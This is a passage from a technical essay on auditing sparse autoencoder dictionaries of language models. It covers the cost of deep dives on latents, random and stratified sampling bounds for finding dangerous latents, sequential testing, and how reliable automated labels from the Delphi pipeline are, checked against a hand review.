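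These dictionaries are also incomplete. In a passage Burget quotes, Templeton and colleagues think it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of a full set of features.

### Whether "impossible" is the right word

If a researcher costs $100 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration, spending ten hours on each of a million latents would cost $1 billion. A large technology company could pay that. It would have more trouble finding 5,600 people who know how to do the work, and it would then have to check that they did it well. There are also several ways to make the job smaller.

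Auditors can skip dead latents. In the largest Claude dictionary, this reduces the number of latents to audit from 34 million to about 12 million, and the central estimate from 190,000 person-years to 67,000. Only about 2% of the latents in the million-latent dictionary are dead, so skipping them there saves very little.

Grouping near-duplicate latents would save more time. In one of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in its own kind of text. The researchers suggest studying a coarse dictionary first to learn the broad categories, then a finer one for the details. An auditor could sort a million latents into groups of ten, give one latent in each group a ten-hour deep dive and check the other nine for an hour each. The average would then fall to 1.9 hours per latent, and the total to about 1,060 person-years.

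Latents that look like duplicates may not be. Of the three base64 latents in the main 2023 dictionary, one responded more to letters and another to digits. The third responded to strings that encode ordinary text, but the researchers worked this out only after noticing that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, and decoding the texts that activated it most. An auditor with an hour for that latent might well have treated it as a duplicate of the other two. The same mistake could happen with a latent for one particular kind of deception in a group of latents about fiction.

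Crowdsourcing would make up for the shortage of researchers. Crowdworkers have done simple versions of the task for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), writing descriptions of latents and rating how interpretable and how complex each one was. Having five people each spend ten minutes on every latent in a million-latent dictionary would cost about $17 million at $20 an hour. That is practical, but it would pay for ratings rather than deep dives.

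A language model may be able to replace crowdworkers on simple tasks. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators with high-school-level English predicted from written explanations whether latents would be active on given texts. They covered 30 latents with 450 predictions each, and GPT-5-mini, a small commercial language model, agreed with them 97.3% of the time. Designing a paraphrase that keeps a concept while changing all of its typical words is harder, and none of these studies asked crowdworkers to do it.

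Better tools might shorten the work for trained researchers too. Birardi says that his software, which sorts the latents in an attribution graph by how they respond to variations of the prompt, cuts the initial analysis from hours to minutes. He tested it on five short prompts, and his evidence is correlational. He lists ablation and steering as future work, so the software speeds up forming hypotheses but not testing them.

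In the central column of the estimate, reading examples, judging specificity and sensitivity, and writing up take 4.5 of the ten hours. Even if tools did everything else, a million latents would take 2,500 person-years. Using the groups of ten as well, with one 4.5-hour deep dive and nine one-hour checks per group, would reduce the average to 1.35 hours per latent. The total would then be 750 person-years, or 15 years of work for fifty people. That is no longer absurd, but it covers only one place in one model.

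### When the dictionary changes

All of these savings assume that a latent's audit stays valid. Joseph Bloom, commenting on Burget's post, compared the task to the Human Genome Project, which was too expensive and ambitious for individual researchers. The comparison works for the expense, but the genome stayed essentially unchanged during the project. Developers may get a new dictionary each time they update their models or find a better way to train SAEs, so a dictionary could be replaced before its audit is finished.

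Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many latents survive a fairly mild change. They varied only the amount of data, keeping the language model, dictionary size and training settings fixed. The reference dictionary was designed for 500 million activations, and the smaller runs used between 5 and 50 million. They paired the latents of each small run one to one with those of the reference to maximize the total similarity of the paired directions, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. A latent can have the same partner both times and still point in a rather different direction from it, so they also counted strict matches, whose directions line up closely.

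In Gemma 2 2B, the share of strict matches was 2% for a run on 5 million activations and 29% for a run on 50 million. The runs on 25 and 50 million activations still produced good dictionaries by the usual standard, since the language model predicted text almost as well from their reconstructions as from the reference's. A developer could therefore replace one dictionary with another and see little loss of quality, even though most of the slots would hold different latents.

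If a team had spent 5,600 person-years on a million latents and 29% of them recurred in the next dictionary, about 3,900 person-years of work would have to be redone. The experiment used much smaller dictionaries, and developers don't usually retrain with ten times the data, so this example only illustrates the scale of the problem.

Retrained dictionaries tend to span similar spaces even when their individual latents differ. In earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues summarise, the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. It is therefore reasonable to treat the lost latents as the least important ones for understanding the model's everyday behaviour, but a latent for a rare and dangerous concept would also contribute little on average.

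Latents match better when researchers compare which texts activate them, a looser test than comparing their directions. By that test, the latents of the two one-layer models had a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. Still, at a correlation of 0.72, one latent's activation accounts for only about half of the variance in the other's (0.72 squared is 0.52), so the old specificity figure would not be safe to carry over without rerunning the specificity test.

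The tests carry over better than the results. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network from the curve-detector studies. It reused artificial curve images that Cammarata and colleagues had designed in 2020 to test neurons, and found latents for curves at angles between those the known neurons detect. The images worked on the new latents because they test for a concept, regardless of which component represents it.

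The same goes for a detector for Arabic script or a set of tricky texts about deception. In the central estimate, the description, the detector and the counterexamples take four of the ten hours. When a concept recurs, an auditor with a good library could save those four hours but would still need the other six.

### What would have to change

Fifty people work 90,000 hours in a year, enough for ten-hour deep dives on 9,000 latents. That is 0.9% of a million-latent dictionary.

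The dictionary could be much smaller, with around 9,000 live latents that still captured what the model represents. The trend is toward larger dictionaries, though, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents for the same quality of reconstruction. A deep dive could instead take 5.4 minutes of human time, but software would have to design and run the tests and interpret most of the results, leaving a person to read a summary. Or someone could find a sound reason to skip 99% of the latents, so that the 9,000 deep dives cover the ones that need them.

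In each case the results would also have to last. A developer could freeze the dictionary for as long as anyone relies on the audit, but that only works while the model stays the same. Otherwise the same latents would have to reappear each time someone trains a new dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, training on part of it will settle on the same latents as training on all of it, under certain conditions. The conditions include that only one set of directions is best for the training objective and that training comes close to finding it. If several sets are equally good, more data will not make the dictionaries agree.

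## Auditing a random sample of latents

An auditor who has time for deep dives on less than 1% of a dictionary's latents can choose those latents at random. The results then apply to the whole dictionary, because every latent had the same chance of being chosen. But a random sample gives a rate, such as the share of latents with wrong labels, and some audit questions are not about rates.

### Estimating a rate

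Suppose a team draws 400 latents at random from a million, gives each a deep dive and finds that 152 of them, or 38%, don't match the concept in their label. For a rate p measured on n latents, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √(0.38 × 0.62 / 400) ≈ 0.024

and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 38% ± 4.8 points. At ten hours per deep dive, this takes a little over two person-years, compared with 5,600 for the whole dictionary. The dictionary's size hardly matters, since the formula contains n but not the number of latents. A sample of 400 from the 12 million live latents of the largest Claude dictionary would have the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many deep dives.

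The 1.96 rule is an approximation. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a stricter rule, Hoeffding's inequality, for experiments that intervene on a model's internals. It holds at any sample size, for any score between 0 and 1. To get within ε of the true average with a probability of error of at most δ, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

which comes to 738 latents for ±5 points at 95% confidence. The approximation asks for about 360. Both rules assume that the team fixes n before it sees any results.

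### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose the team is looking for dangerous latents and finds none in a random sample of 300. If a share p of the dictionary is dangerous, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. (The rule of three approximates this upper bound as roughly 3/n when a sample of n contains no cases.) The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the latents are dangerous, but in a dictionary of a million latents that could still mean 10,000 dangerous ones.

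An absence claim needs the sample to catch even a few dangerous latents. If k of the N latents are dangerous and the team draws n, each dangerous latent escapes with probability 1 − n/N. As long as k is small compared with N, the escapes are almost independent, so all k escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^k. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/k))

| Dangerous latents in a million | Deep dives for a 95% chance of drawing at least one | Person-years at ten hours each |
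|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 5,300 |
| 10 | 259,000 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 29,500 | 164 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1.7 |

Fifty people can do 9,000 deep dives in a year. With latents chosen at random, they would have a 60% chance of examining at least one dangerous latent if the dictionary contained 100 of them, a 9% chance if it contained ten, and a 0.9% chance if it contained one.

These figures assume that a deep dive always recognises a dangerous latent. If it does so only 80% of the time, n/N in the formula becomes 0.8n/N, and the sample for ten dangerous latents rises from 259,000 to about 324,000. For a single dangerous latent, no sample is large enough, because even a deep dive on every latent would find it only 80% of the time.

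A larger dictionary can make a dangerous concept harder to find by random sampling, even if it splits the concept among several latents. In the Claude dictionaries, San Francisco had one latent in the million-latent version, two in the next size and eleven in the largest. If a dangerous concept split the same way, the team would need to draw one of 11 latents from 12 million live ones. That would take nearly 3 million deep dives, about three times as many as finding the single latent in the million-latent dictionary.

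The bound also depends on the draws being random. None of the 2,200 candidates that Ma and colleagues tested met their definition of a reasoning latent. The rule of three would put reasoning latents below 0.14% of all latents, but the researchers had not drawn the candidates at random. They also chose candidates using at most the first 64 tokens of each text, so the result does not cover latents that become active only late in a long argument.

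### Which latents are in the pool

Before sampling, the team has to decide which latents are eligible. Dead latents are an obvious exclusion because, in the largest Claude dictionary, a sample of 400 drawn from all the slots would contain only about 140 live latents, and the margin of error would grow from 4.8 percentage points to about 8.

Very rare latents are harder to audit because there may be too little text to test them on. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports this problem in dictionaries for two small Pythia models. The twelve latents that first ranked as most selective had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an intervention test. Ranking latents by how often they were active had the opposite problem, because the top of the list filled up with latents that were always on, each with "the" as its top token. Filtering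 left between 605 and 1,453 latents in each dictionary of 6,144 or 8,192, and the researchers tested 150. They also removed from the denominator any latent that turned out to be too rare to judge.

A failure rate from such a study describes only the latents that remained after filtering. Suppose a filter removes 79% of the latents, as in Tian and colleagues' sensitivity study, and 38% of the rest fail. The failure rate for the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the excluded latents fail, to 87%, if all of them do. A larger sample from the same pool wouldn't narrow that range, so an auditor should report how many latents each exclusion removed.

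A safer way to handle rare latents is to keep them in and divide the dictionary into strata, groups of latents with similar activation frequency, and sample each group separately. Suppose half the latents are rare, 40% are of middling frequency and 10% are frequent. The team gives deep dives to 150, 150 and 100 of them, and finds failure rates of 60%, 20% and 5%. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the dictionary gives

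0.5 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 38.5%.

Dividing the 125 failures by the 400 deep dives would give 31%, which is too low because frequent latents make up a quarter of the sample but only a tenth of the dictionary. The overall margin of 4.7 points is hardly better than a simple random sample would give. The main benefit is that the team now knows the rare latents are much worse than the others.

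### How the frequency band changed a result

A study of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, shows how much the choice of band can matter. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested whether latents that reappear when the dictionary is retrained are easier to interpret. For each latent, they showed a language model four stretches of protein on which the latent is active and one intruder, and asked it to pick the intruder. A latent passed if the language model was right at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for guessing.

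The first comparison showed no difference in interpretability between the most and least stable latents. Matching the two groups on activation frequency had put both in a high-frequency band where almost no latent is clearly interpretable. A broader sample showed a correlation between stability and interpretability, but it came partly from latents for single amino acids, which are both stable and easy to interpret.

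They then sampled 150 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, 50 from each of three strata. Of the 141 that passed a density screen, 17 passed the intruder test. Nine of the 17 most stable latents among the 141 passed (53%), compared with 6.5% of the others. They say they chose this band knowing that stability helps there.

They also ran a larger check on 12,204 latents from 21 layers, using protein annotations instead of a language model. The table shows, for each band, how many times more likely the stable latents were to match a known concept than all latents in the band.

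| Activation frequency | Percentiles across all layers together | Percentiles within each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 20th percentile | 1.88 | |
| 20th to 60th | 1.97 | 1.72 |
| 60th to 80th | 1.08 | 1.47 and 1.44 (two halves) |
| Top fifth | 1.03 | 0.97 and 1.02 (two halves) |

The set of latents ranked together determines which ones fall in the "60th to 80th percentile". An auditor who sampled only that band could report a clear benefit or none, depending on that set, and many readers would overlook the choice.

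Of the 141 latents, 17 passed, or 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 18%. This pass rate needs the same caution, because the interval accounts only for random sampling within that band and not for the choice of pass mark. If the pass mark had been doing significantly better than chance, 61 of the 141 would have passed, or 43%.

### Weighting latents by use or effect

A uniform sample counts a latent that affects every answer the same as one that hardly matters. An auditor may instead want to know what share of the model's activity, or of its effect on the output, comes from latents that fail. If the failing latents are mostly weak and rarely active, 38% of latents might fail while accounting for only a few percent of the effect.

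*Dissecting Chronos* (2026) reports 392 ablations of single latents in Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. Every ablation made the forecasts worse, but by very different amounts. In one layer, the most influential latent had 30.5 times the effect of the median. In the final encoder layer, the ratio was 3.9 in one set of ablations and only 1.03 in a larger set. If a million-latent dictionary had 100 latents that dominant, a uniform sample of 400 would have about a 4% chance of including any of them.

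A latent's activation is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which the model completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the latent that ranked first on an activation-based score barely changed this probability, while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after the main analysis, but the general result agrees with it. A prediction from the model's gradients, which takes one backward pass per prompt, got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was an effect, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear probe on the activations.

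A team can sample influential latents more heavily and still estimate the rate for the whole dictionary by dividing each latent's result by its chance of being drawn relative to the average latent. Asiaee's method limits these corrections by mixing uniform draws with draws that favour influential latents. If each kind makes up half the sample, a latent that the second kind picks 30 times as often as average is 0.5 + 0.5 × 30 = 15.5 times as likely to be drawn overall, so its result counts 1/15.5. A latent that the second kind never picks counts double, which is the maximum.

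Gradients measure effects on particular outputs for particular prompts. A latent for a rare, dangerous behaviour may score almost nothing on ordinary text, so weighting by effect is a bad way to look for rare threats, though it describes the model's everyday behaviour well.

### Stopping early

Deep dives take a lot of time, so a team would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Sequential testing allows this. It goes back to Abraham Wald's work of 1945, and *Optimized Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026) lists quality control and medical trials as common uses. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow early stopping, because if a team checks the interval after every 50 latents and stops when it looks good, each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample.

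One remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value. Asiaee's simplest version divides the allowed 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, giving each later one a smaller share. At 400 latents its margin is 14 points, compared with 6.8 for Hoeffding's inequality with a sample size fixed in advance.

Betting methods waste less. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them through a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. Suppose the hypothesis is that at most 20% of labels are wrong. The team starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1.8 for each wrong label and by 0.8 for each right one. If exactly 20% are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the money has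 at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check after every deep dive and reject the hypothesis if the money reaches 20. If the true rate is 38%, reaching 20 takes about 35 deep dives. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses tests of this kind to keep the same guarantee when auditors choose their next cases based on earlier ones.

The 35 deep dives would show that more than 20% of the labels are wrong, but would give only a rough estimate of the actual rate. Asiaee found that betting reduced the sampling needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with the simpler sequence. The saving is largest when the scores vary little, so it should be smaller in an audit with a failure rate near 38%.

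In the 2026 workshop paper *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera applies betting to single latents. For each candidate, the method compares the model's output with and without ablation on one prompt after another and accumulates evidence that the model needs the latent. If 1,000 latents did nothing and a team tested each at the 5% level, about 50 would pass by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) criticises manual interpretation, label scoring and ablation studies for not controlling this error. Khera controls it with a procedure called e-BH, which requires stronger evidence for each latent as the number of candidates grows. To accept six latents out of 89 at the 5% level, the winnings on each must reach 89 / (0.05 × 6), or about 297, compared with 20 for a single test.

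The method accepted six of 89 candidates on a standard task for GPT-2 small, in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. A rival method, Model-X knockoffs, accepted none on the same data. The ablation step of a deep dive takes less work and is more reliable with this method. The other 83 candidates may still matter for other tasks, or the test may not have collected enough evidence to accept them.

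### Concepts that no draw can reach

All of these designs sample latents, so a concept without a latent can't appear in the sample. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes specificity, which deep dives measure, from the chance that the dictionary has a latent for an important concept.

Templeton and colleagues tried to measure that chance by starting from concepts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named a concept, such as a physicist, and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then described those latents, and a person judged whether any description identified the concept. Claude could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

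The team also measured how large a dictionary has to be to include a concept of a given rarity. It checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A dictionary with A live latents had an even chance of including a concept that appears slightly less than once in every A tokens. For the largest Claude dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens. Instructions for an obscure weapon could easily appear only once in a billion tokens, and by the same rule a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to have an even chance of including them.

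A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. An audit could therefore miss a dangerous concept that arises from a combination of latents, because each of them could pass its own deep dive.

The latents don't capture all of the model's activity. The three Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the reconstruction error. Models use some of what ends up in the error, which is why GPT-4 predicted text worse from Gao and colleagues' reconstructions. The Pythia dictionaries in *Null Controls* recovered 93% to 99% of the variance, but even 99% doesn't show that a dictionary captures a rare concept, because a rare concept contributes almost nothing to the total variance.

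An auditor can estimate how much a dictionary misses by sampling concepts instead of latents. If the auditor finds latents for 120 of the 200 dangerous topics on a list, the dictionary covers about 60% of that list. This method works only for dangers that somebody has thought to list.

### Using a sample to check cheap labels

Deep dives on a random sample of latents are most useful for measuring how often a faster method is wrong. A language model can label a million latents, and a second one can judge which labels look wrong. The second model also makes mistakes, so its judgments alone give a biased estimate of the error rate. Deep dives on a few hundred randomly chosen latents can correct the bias.

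*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses such a correction, a prediction-powered estimate, for decisions about new versions of language models. The same correction can be applied to labels on latents. Suppose the judge rejects 30% of all the labels. The team gives 400 random latents a deep dive and finds 38% of their labels wrong, while the judge had rejected 31% of the same 400. The judge's rejection rate on the sample was 7 points too low, so the team estimates that 30 + 7 = 37% of all the labels are wrong.

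The margin now depends on how often the judge and the deep dives disagree. If the judge accepts a wrong label in 11% of cases and rejects a good one in 4%, the margin is 3.7 points, compared with 4.8 without the judge. With the judge, about 250 deep dives would be enough to reach 4.8. A judge that guessed at random would widen the margin, so this is worth doing only if the judge is reasonably good. The people doing the deep dives shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, since that could bias them toward agreeing with it.

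The team can improve the estimate further by concentrating deep dives on labels where the judge's confidence is low. If those make up 10% of the labels, the team might sample them at four times the average rate and the rest at two thirds of it. Before averaging, the team divides each difference between the deep dive and the judge by that latent's relative sampling rate, so the estimate still describes the whole dictionary.

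In a safety audit, the most important rate is how often a harmless-sounding label belongs to a dangerous latent. Showing that this rate is too high takes a smaller sample than showing that it is low enough. If 2% of the harmless-sounding labels hide a dangerous latent, 150 deep dives have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is reason enough to distrust the rest. But if 3,000 deep dives find none, the rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. That would be about 1,000 mislabelled dangerous latents per million harmless-sounding labels.

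## Labelling every latent with a language model, and how far to trust the labels

Every latent needs a label before deep dives can show how often labels are wrong, and only a language model can write millions of labels affordably. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to generate and score them, and its software library, Delphi, is free to use. An auditor who relies on Delphi has to know what a good score implies about the latent, because researchers who checked labels by hand found many that were wrong.

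### How the pipeline writes a label

The program runs the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and records where and how strongly each latent activates. For each latent, it picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens that contain an activation, marks the active tokens, and lists their strengths after each snippet. Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, reads the 40 snippets and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses this label to pick out activating snippets from a list that also contains non-activating ones, and the label's score is the accuracy of those picks.

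The label depends on which 40 snippets Llama is shown. Over a test set of more than 500 latents, sampling snippets from the whole range of activation gave better scores on average than using only the strongest ones. For one latent, Llama's label from the strongest snippets was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. With snippets from the whole range, Llama added "buff" and "Buffy", and the label's accuracy on whole snippets rose from 74% to 93%. Sampling the whole range did worse for another latent, which responds to descriptions of food. Llama identified the topic from the strongest snippets, and that label scored 89%. Its label from the whole range was a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, hardly better than guessing.

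The pipeline can't label a latent that never activates in the sample text. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never activated in the 10 million tokens and 30% activated no more than 200 times. When Paulo and colleagues tried a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. The choice of corpus therefore determined whether about 18,000 latents could be labelled. Latents that depend on long stretches of text are also hard to label, because 32 tokens may not contain what activates them. The researchers left those for future work.

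### Four ways to score a label

In July 2024 EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the pipeline, published an early account of it. The account borrows an example from Gao and colleagues, in which a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose this latent has an activation of 6 on "stop" in the snippet "please don't stop now" and is inactive on the other words.

Researchers at OpenAI introduced simulation, the oldest scoring method, for neurons in 2023. The scoring model uses the label to predict the latent's activation on every token, for example 0, 0, 7, 0. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values over many tokens.

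In detection, the scoring model only has to pick out which whole snippets activate the latent, as in the test McDougall and colleagues use. It doesn't have to identify "stop" as the active word.

Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the right word in a snippet. Some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scoring model uses the label to judge whether the marks are correct. If the latent fires on "stop" in "please don't stop now", the model should accept a mark on "stop" and reject one on "please".

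Intervention scoring is the only one of the four that measures what a latent causes. The researchers force the latent to be active while the audited model writes a continuation, and ask whether the result makes the label more plausible. The score is the average over many prompts of

log p(label | text written with the intervention) − log p(label | text written without it)

where p is the probability that a scoring model gives to the label after reading the text. If the label has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the forced text and 1 in 8,000 after the ordinary text, that prompt contributes ln 8, or about 2.1. A strong enough push makes the model write the same few words whatever the prompt, which is easy to describe but tells a researcher little. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's next-token predictions by the same average amount.

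They also tried two cheaper scores. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the snippets into lists of numbers, then checks whether the activating snippets lie closer to the label than the other snippets do. Surprisal scoring checks whether reading the label makes activating snippets easier to predict. The table gives the estimated cost of each score and its rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels.

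| Score | Cost for 100,000 latents, 100 snippets each | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | | 0.34 |

The human raters scored each label against one snippet at a time, on a four-point scale from "not related" to "describes the activation". This would seldom reveal that a label is too broad. For example, the label "the word stop" fits the snippet "please don't stop now" even if the latent fires on only some uses of the word.

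The same label often scores high on one test and low on another. One latent is active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label, which describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked word was always such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, because nearly any English sentence contains one. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scoring model could recognise such an address when it was marked, but it couldn't predict which parts of the address would activate the latent.

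### What labels cost

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million labels with Llama 3.1 70B costs $200. Scoring them costs far more, because the scoring model has to read so many snippets. At 100 snippets per latent, detection costs $5,880 per million latents and fuzzing costs $6,760. Labelling a million latents and scoring them both ways would cost about $12,800. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scoring model, scoring alone would cost about $117,000.

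In July 2024, EleutherAI had given a much lower total, estimating that labelling 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The token counts behind its price table match a single scoring prompt of five snippets per latent. If a label's true accuracy is 74%, a score from five snippets has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, which makes it hard to distinguish a good label from a bad one. With 100 snippets, the standard error is about 4 points.

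These prices are out of date, but the token counts still allow an estimate. EleutherAI counted about 960 tokens read and 30 written for each label. Scoring a label by detection and fuzzing on 100 snippets takes another 36,600 read and 490 written. Suppose a small commercial model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, which are round figures to replace with current prices. A million labels then cost about $1,100, and scoring them both ways costs about $39,000. Labelling and scoring the 12 million live latents of the largest Claude dictionary would cost about $480,000, the same as 480 ten-hour deep dives at $100 an hour.

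### Labels that are too broad

Suppose the pipeline labels the "don't stop" latent "the word stop". This label passes nearly every test above. It correctly predicts the activation in "please don't stop now", and the marked word is always "stop". Detection should catch the error because it includes snippets that don't activate the latent. But the pipeline draws those snippets at random, and few contain "stop", so the scoring model correctly rejects most of them and the label scores nearly perfectly. If one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't", the label wrongly predicts activation on the other nine.

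Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random snippets can't show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in some contexts. A better test would use snippets that activate other latents with similar directions. EleutherAI tried this but did not thoroughly account for latents that are active together, and moved the results to an appendix. Two studies that Paulo and colleagues cite found that many labels couldn't distinguish a latent from its close neighbours.

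Another check is to have a language model write texts that fit the label and see whether they activate the latent. When EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 labels from a GPT-2 dictionary, a significant fraction of the labels had no text that activated the latent. Either the model wrote poor texts or the labels left out some necessary context.

A latent with poor sensitivity can also be described as a latent whose label is too broad. The latent misses nine cases in ten if its label is "the word stop", but none if its label is "stop after don't or won't". Tian and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity without labels. In their preliminary experiments, adding an automated label to the prompt for the imitated texts made those texts less likely to activate the latent. From the samples they read, they believe some labels were too general and imprecise.

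In their final results, label scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24 over 2,061 latents). Paulo and colleagues found higher label scores in wider dictionaries, where average sensitivity is lower, so an auditor who chose a dictionary by its label scores would tend to choose one with less sensitive latents.

### What an accuracy of 75% means

In Paulo and colleagues' tests on the Gemma 2 9B dictionary, the median label scored 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection. A random label scored 51%, and latents of an untrained SAE scored about 55%. The labels clearly contain information about their latents. But half of the snippets in these tests activate the latent, and almost none do in ordinary text, so the scores don't show how well a label would pick out activating snippets in ordinary text.

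A label with a respectable score may be a poor guide to where in a large body of text a latent is active. Suppose a latent is active in one of every thousand snippets, and its label is right about 74% of the active snippets and 74% of the silent ones. Out of a million snippets, 1,000 activate the latent, and the label picks out 740 of them. It also picks out 26% of the 999,000 silent snippets, or about 260,000. Only 0.3% of the snippets it picks out activate the latent. If the label were wrong about 1% of the silent snippets instead, the figure would rise only to 7%.

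The untrained SAE is a useful control, but an SAE trained on a network with shuffled weights would be a stricter one. Bricken and colleagues trained such an SAE and found latents that fire on a single word, which would probably score well with labels like "the word span".

### Nineteen failures among fifty labels

In autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand as part of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentored AI safety research program. They took the first 50 latents of a 16,000-latent dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, labelled by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and wrote their own description of each.

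To pass, a label had to account for most of the latent's activations, fit in one or two short sentences, have clear boundaries, hold up against attempts to disprove it, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed at least one of these criteria.

| Kind of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Lists of tokens that leave out a recurring paragraph-break pattern |
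| Describes the input when the latent is about the output | 7 | Describes what comes before a word to do with applications, when the latent anticipates that word |
| Wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a latent that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on days and time ranges, where 14 would do |

If the 50 latents were a random sample, the failure rate for the dictionary would lie between about 26% and 52%. They were the first 50 by number, so the interval is only a rough guide. The standard was also strict, and the people who set it did the judging. The three labels in the last row were accurate but hard to use, and if they aren't counted as failures, the rate is 32%.

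The 14 failures in the first two rows would matter most to an auditor because the labels look reasonable. A reader may be suspicious of a label like "short substrings", but would get no warning from one that describes a real pattern in the input when the latent's effect is something else.

### Why the experts scored lower

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared three ways of labelling 27 latents. Delphi produced the first set of labels. A language model agent produced the second, and could test its guesses by writing texts, reading weaker activations and steering the model. Experienced interpretability researchers wrote the third using the Neuronpedia website, where they could try out prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all the labels.

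| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best label for only one of the 27 latents. The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the others, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two figures are averages. The experts' average is 16 points below Delphi's.

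One explanation is that the experts' labels are worse. A label should let its reader predict when the latent is active, and Haiku predicted this less accurately with theirs. The view that they are better rests on the judgement of the researchers, who had asked for labels that met their own five criteria. For latent 7, the expert's label about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A scoring model that didn't understand a label would score near 50% on a balanced test, so scores this low suggest that the label and the snippets conflict. They could also come from a test made up mostly of activating snippets, if the scoring model answered "no" to nearly all of them. The researchers say that the label held up in manual testing.

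Parkhamchuk and Payne favour the other explanation, that accurate detail lowers a label's score. Their best evidence is latent 1. Delphi labelled it "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which scored 59%, said that it responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". But the expert's label covers everything that Delphi's does, and "thus far" and "to date" are too rare in random snippets to cause many false alarms, so a reader who applied both labels correctly would get nearly the same score from each. Haiku must have lost most of the 38 points by applying the longer label badly. The label's form may also have contributed, since Delphi's instructions present labels as short phrases such as "male pronouns".

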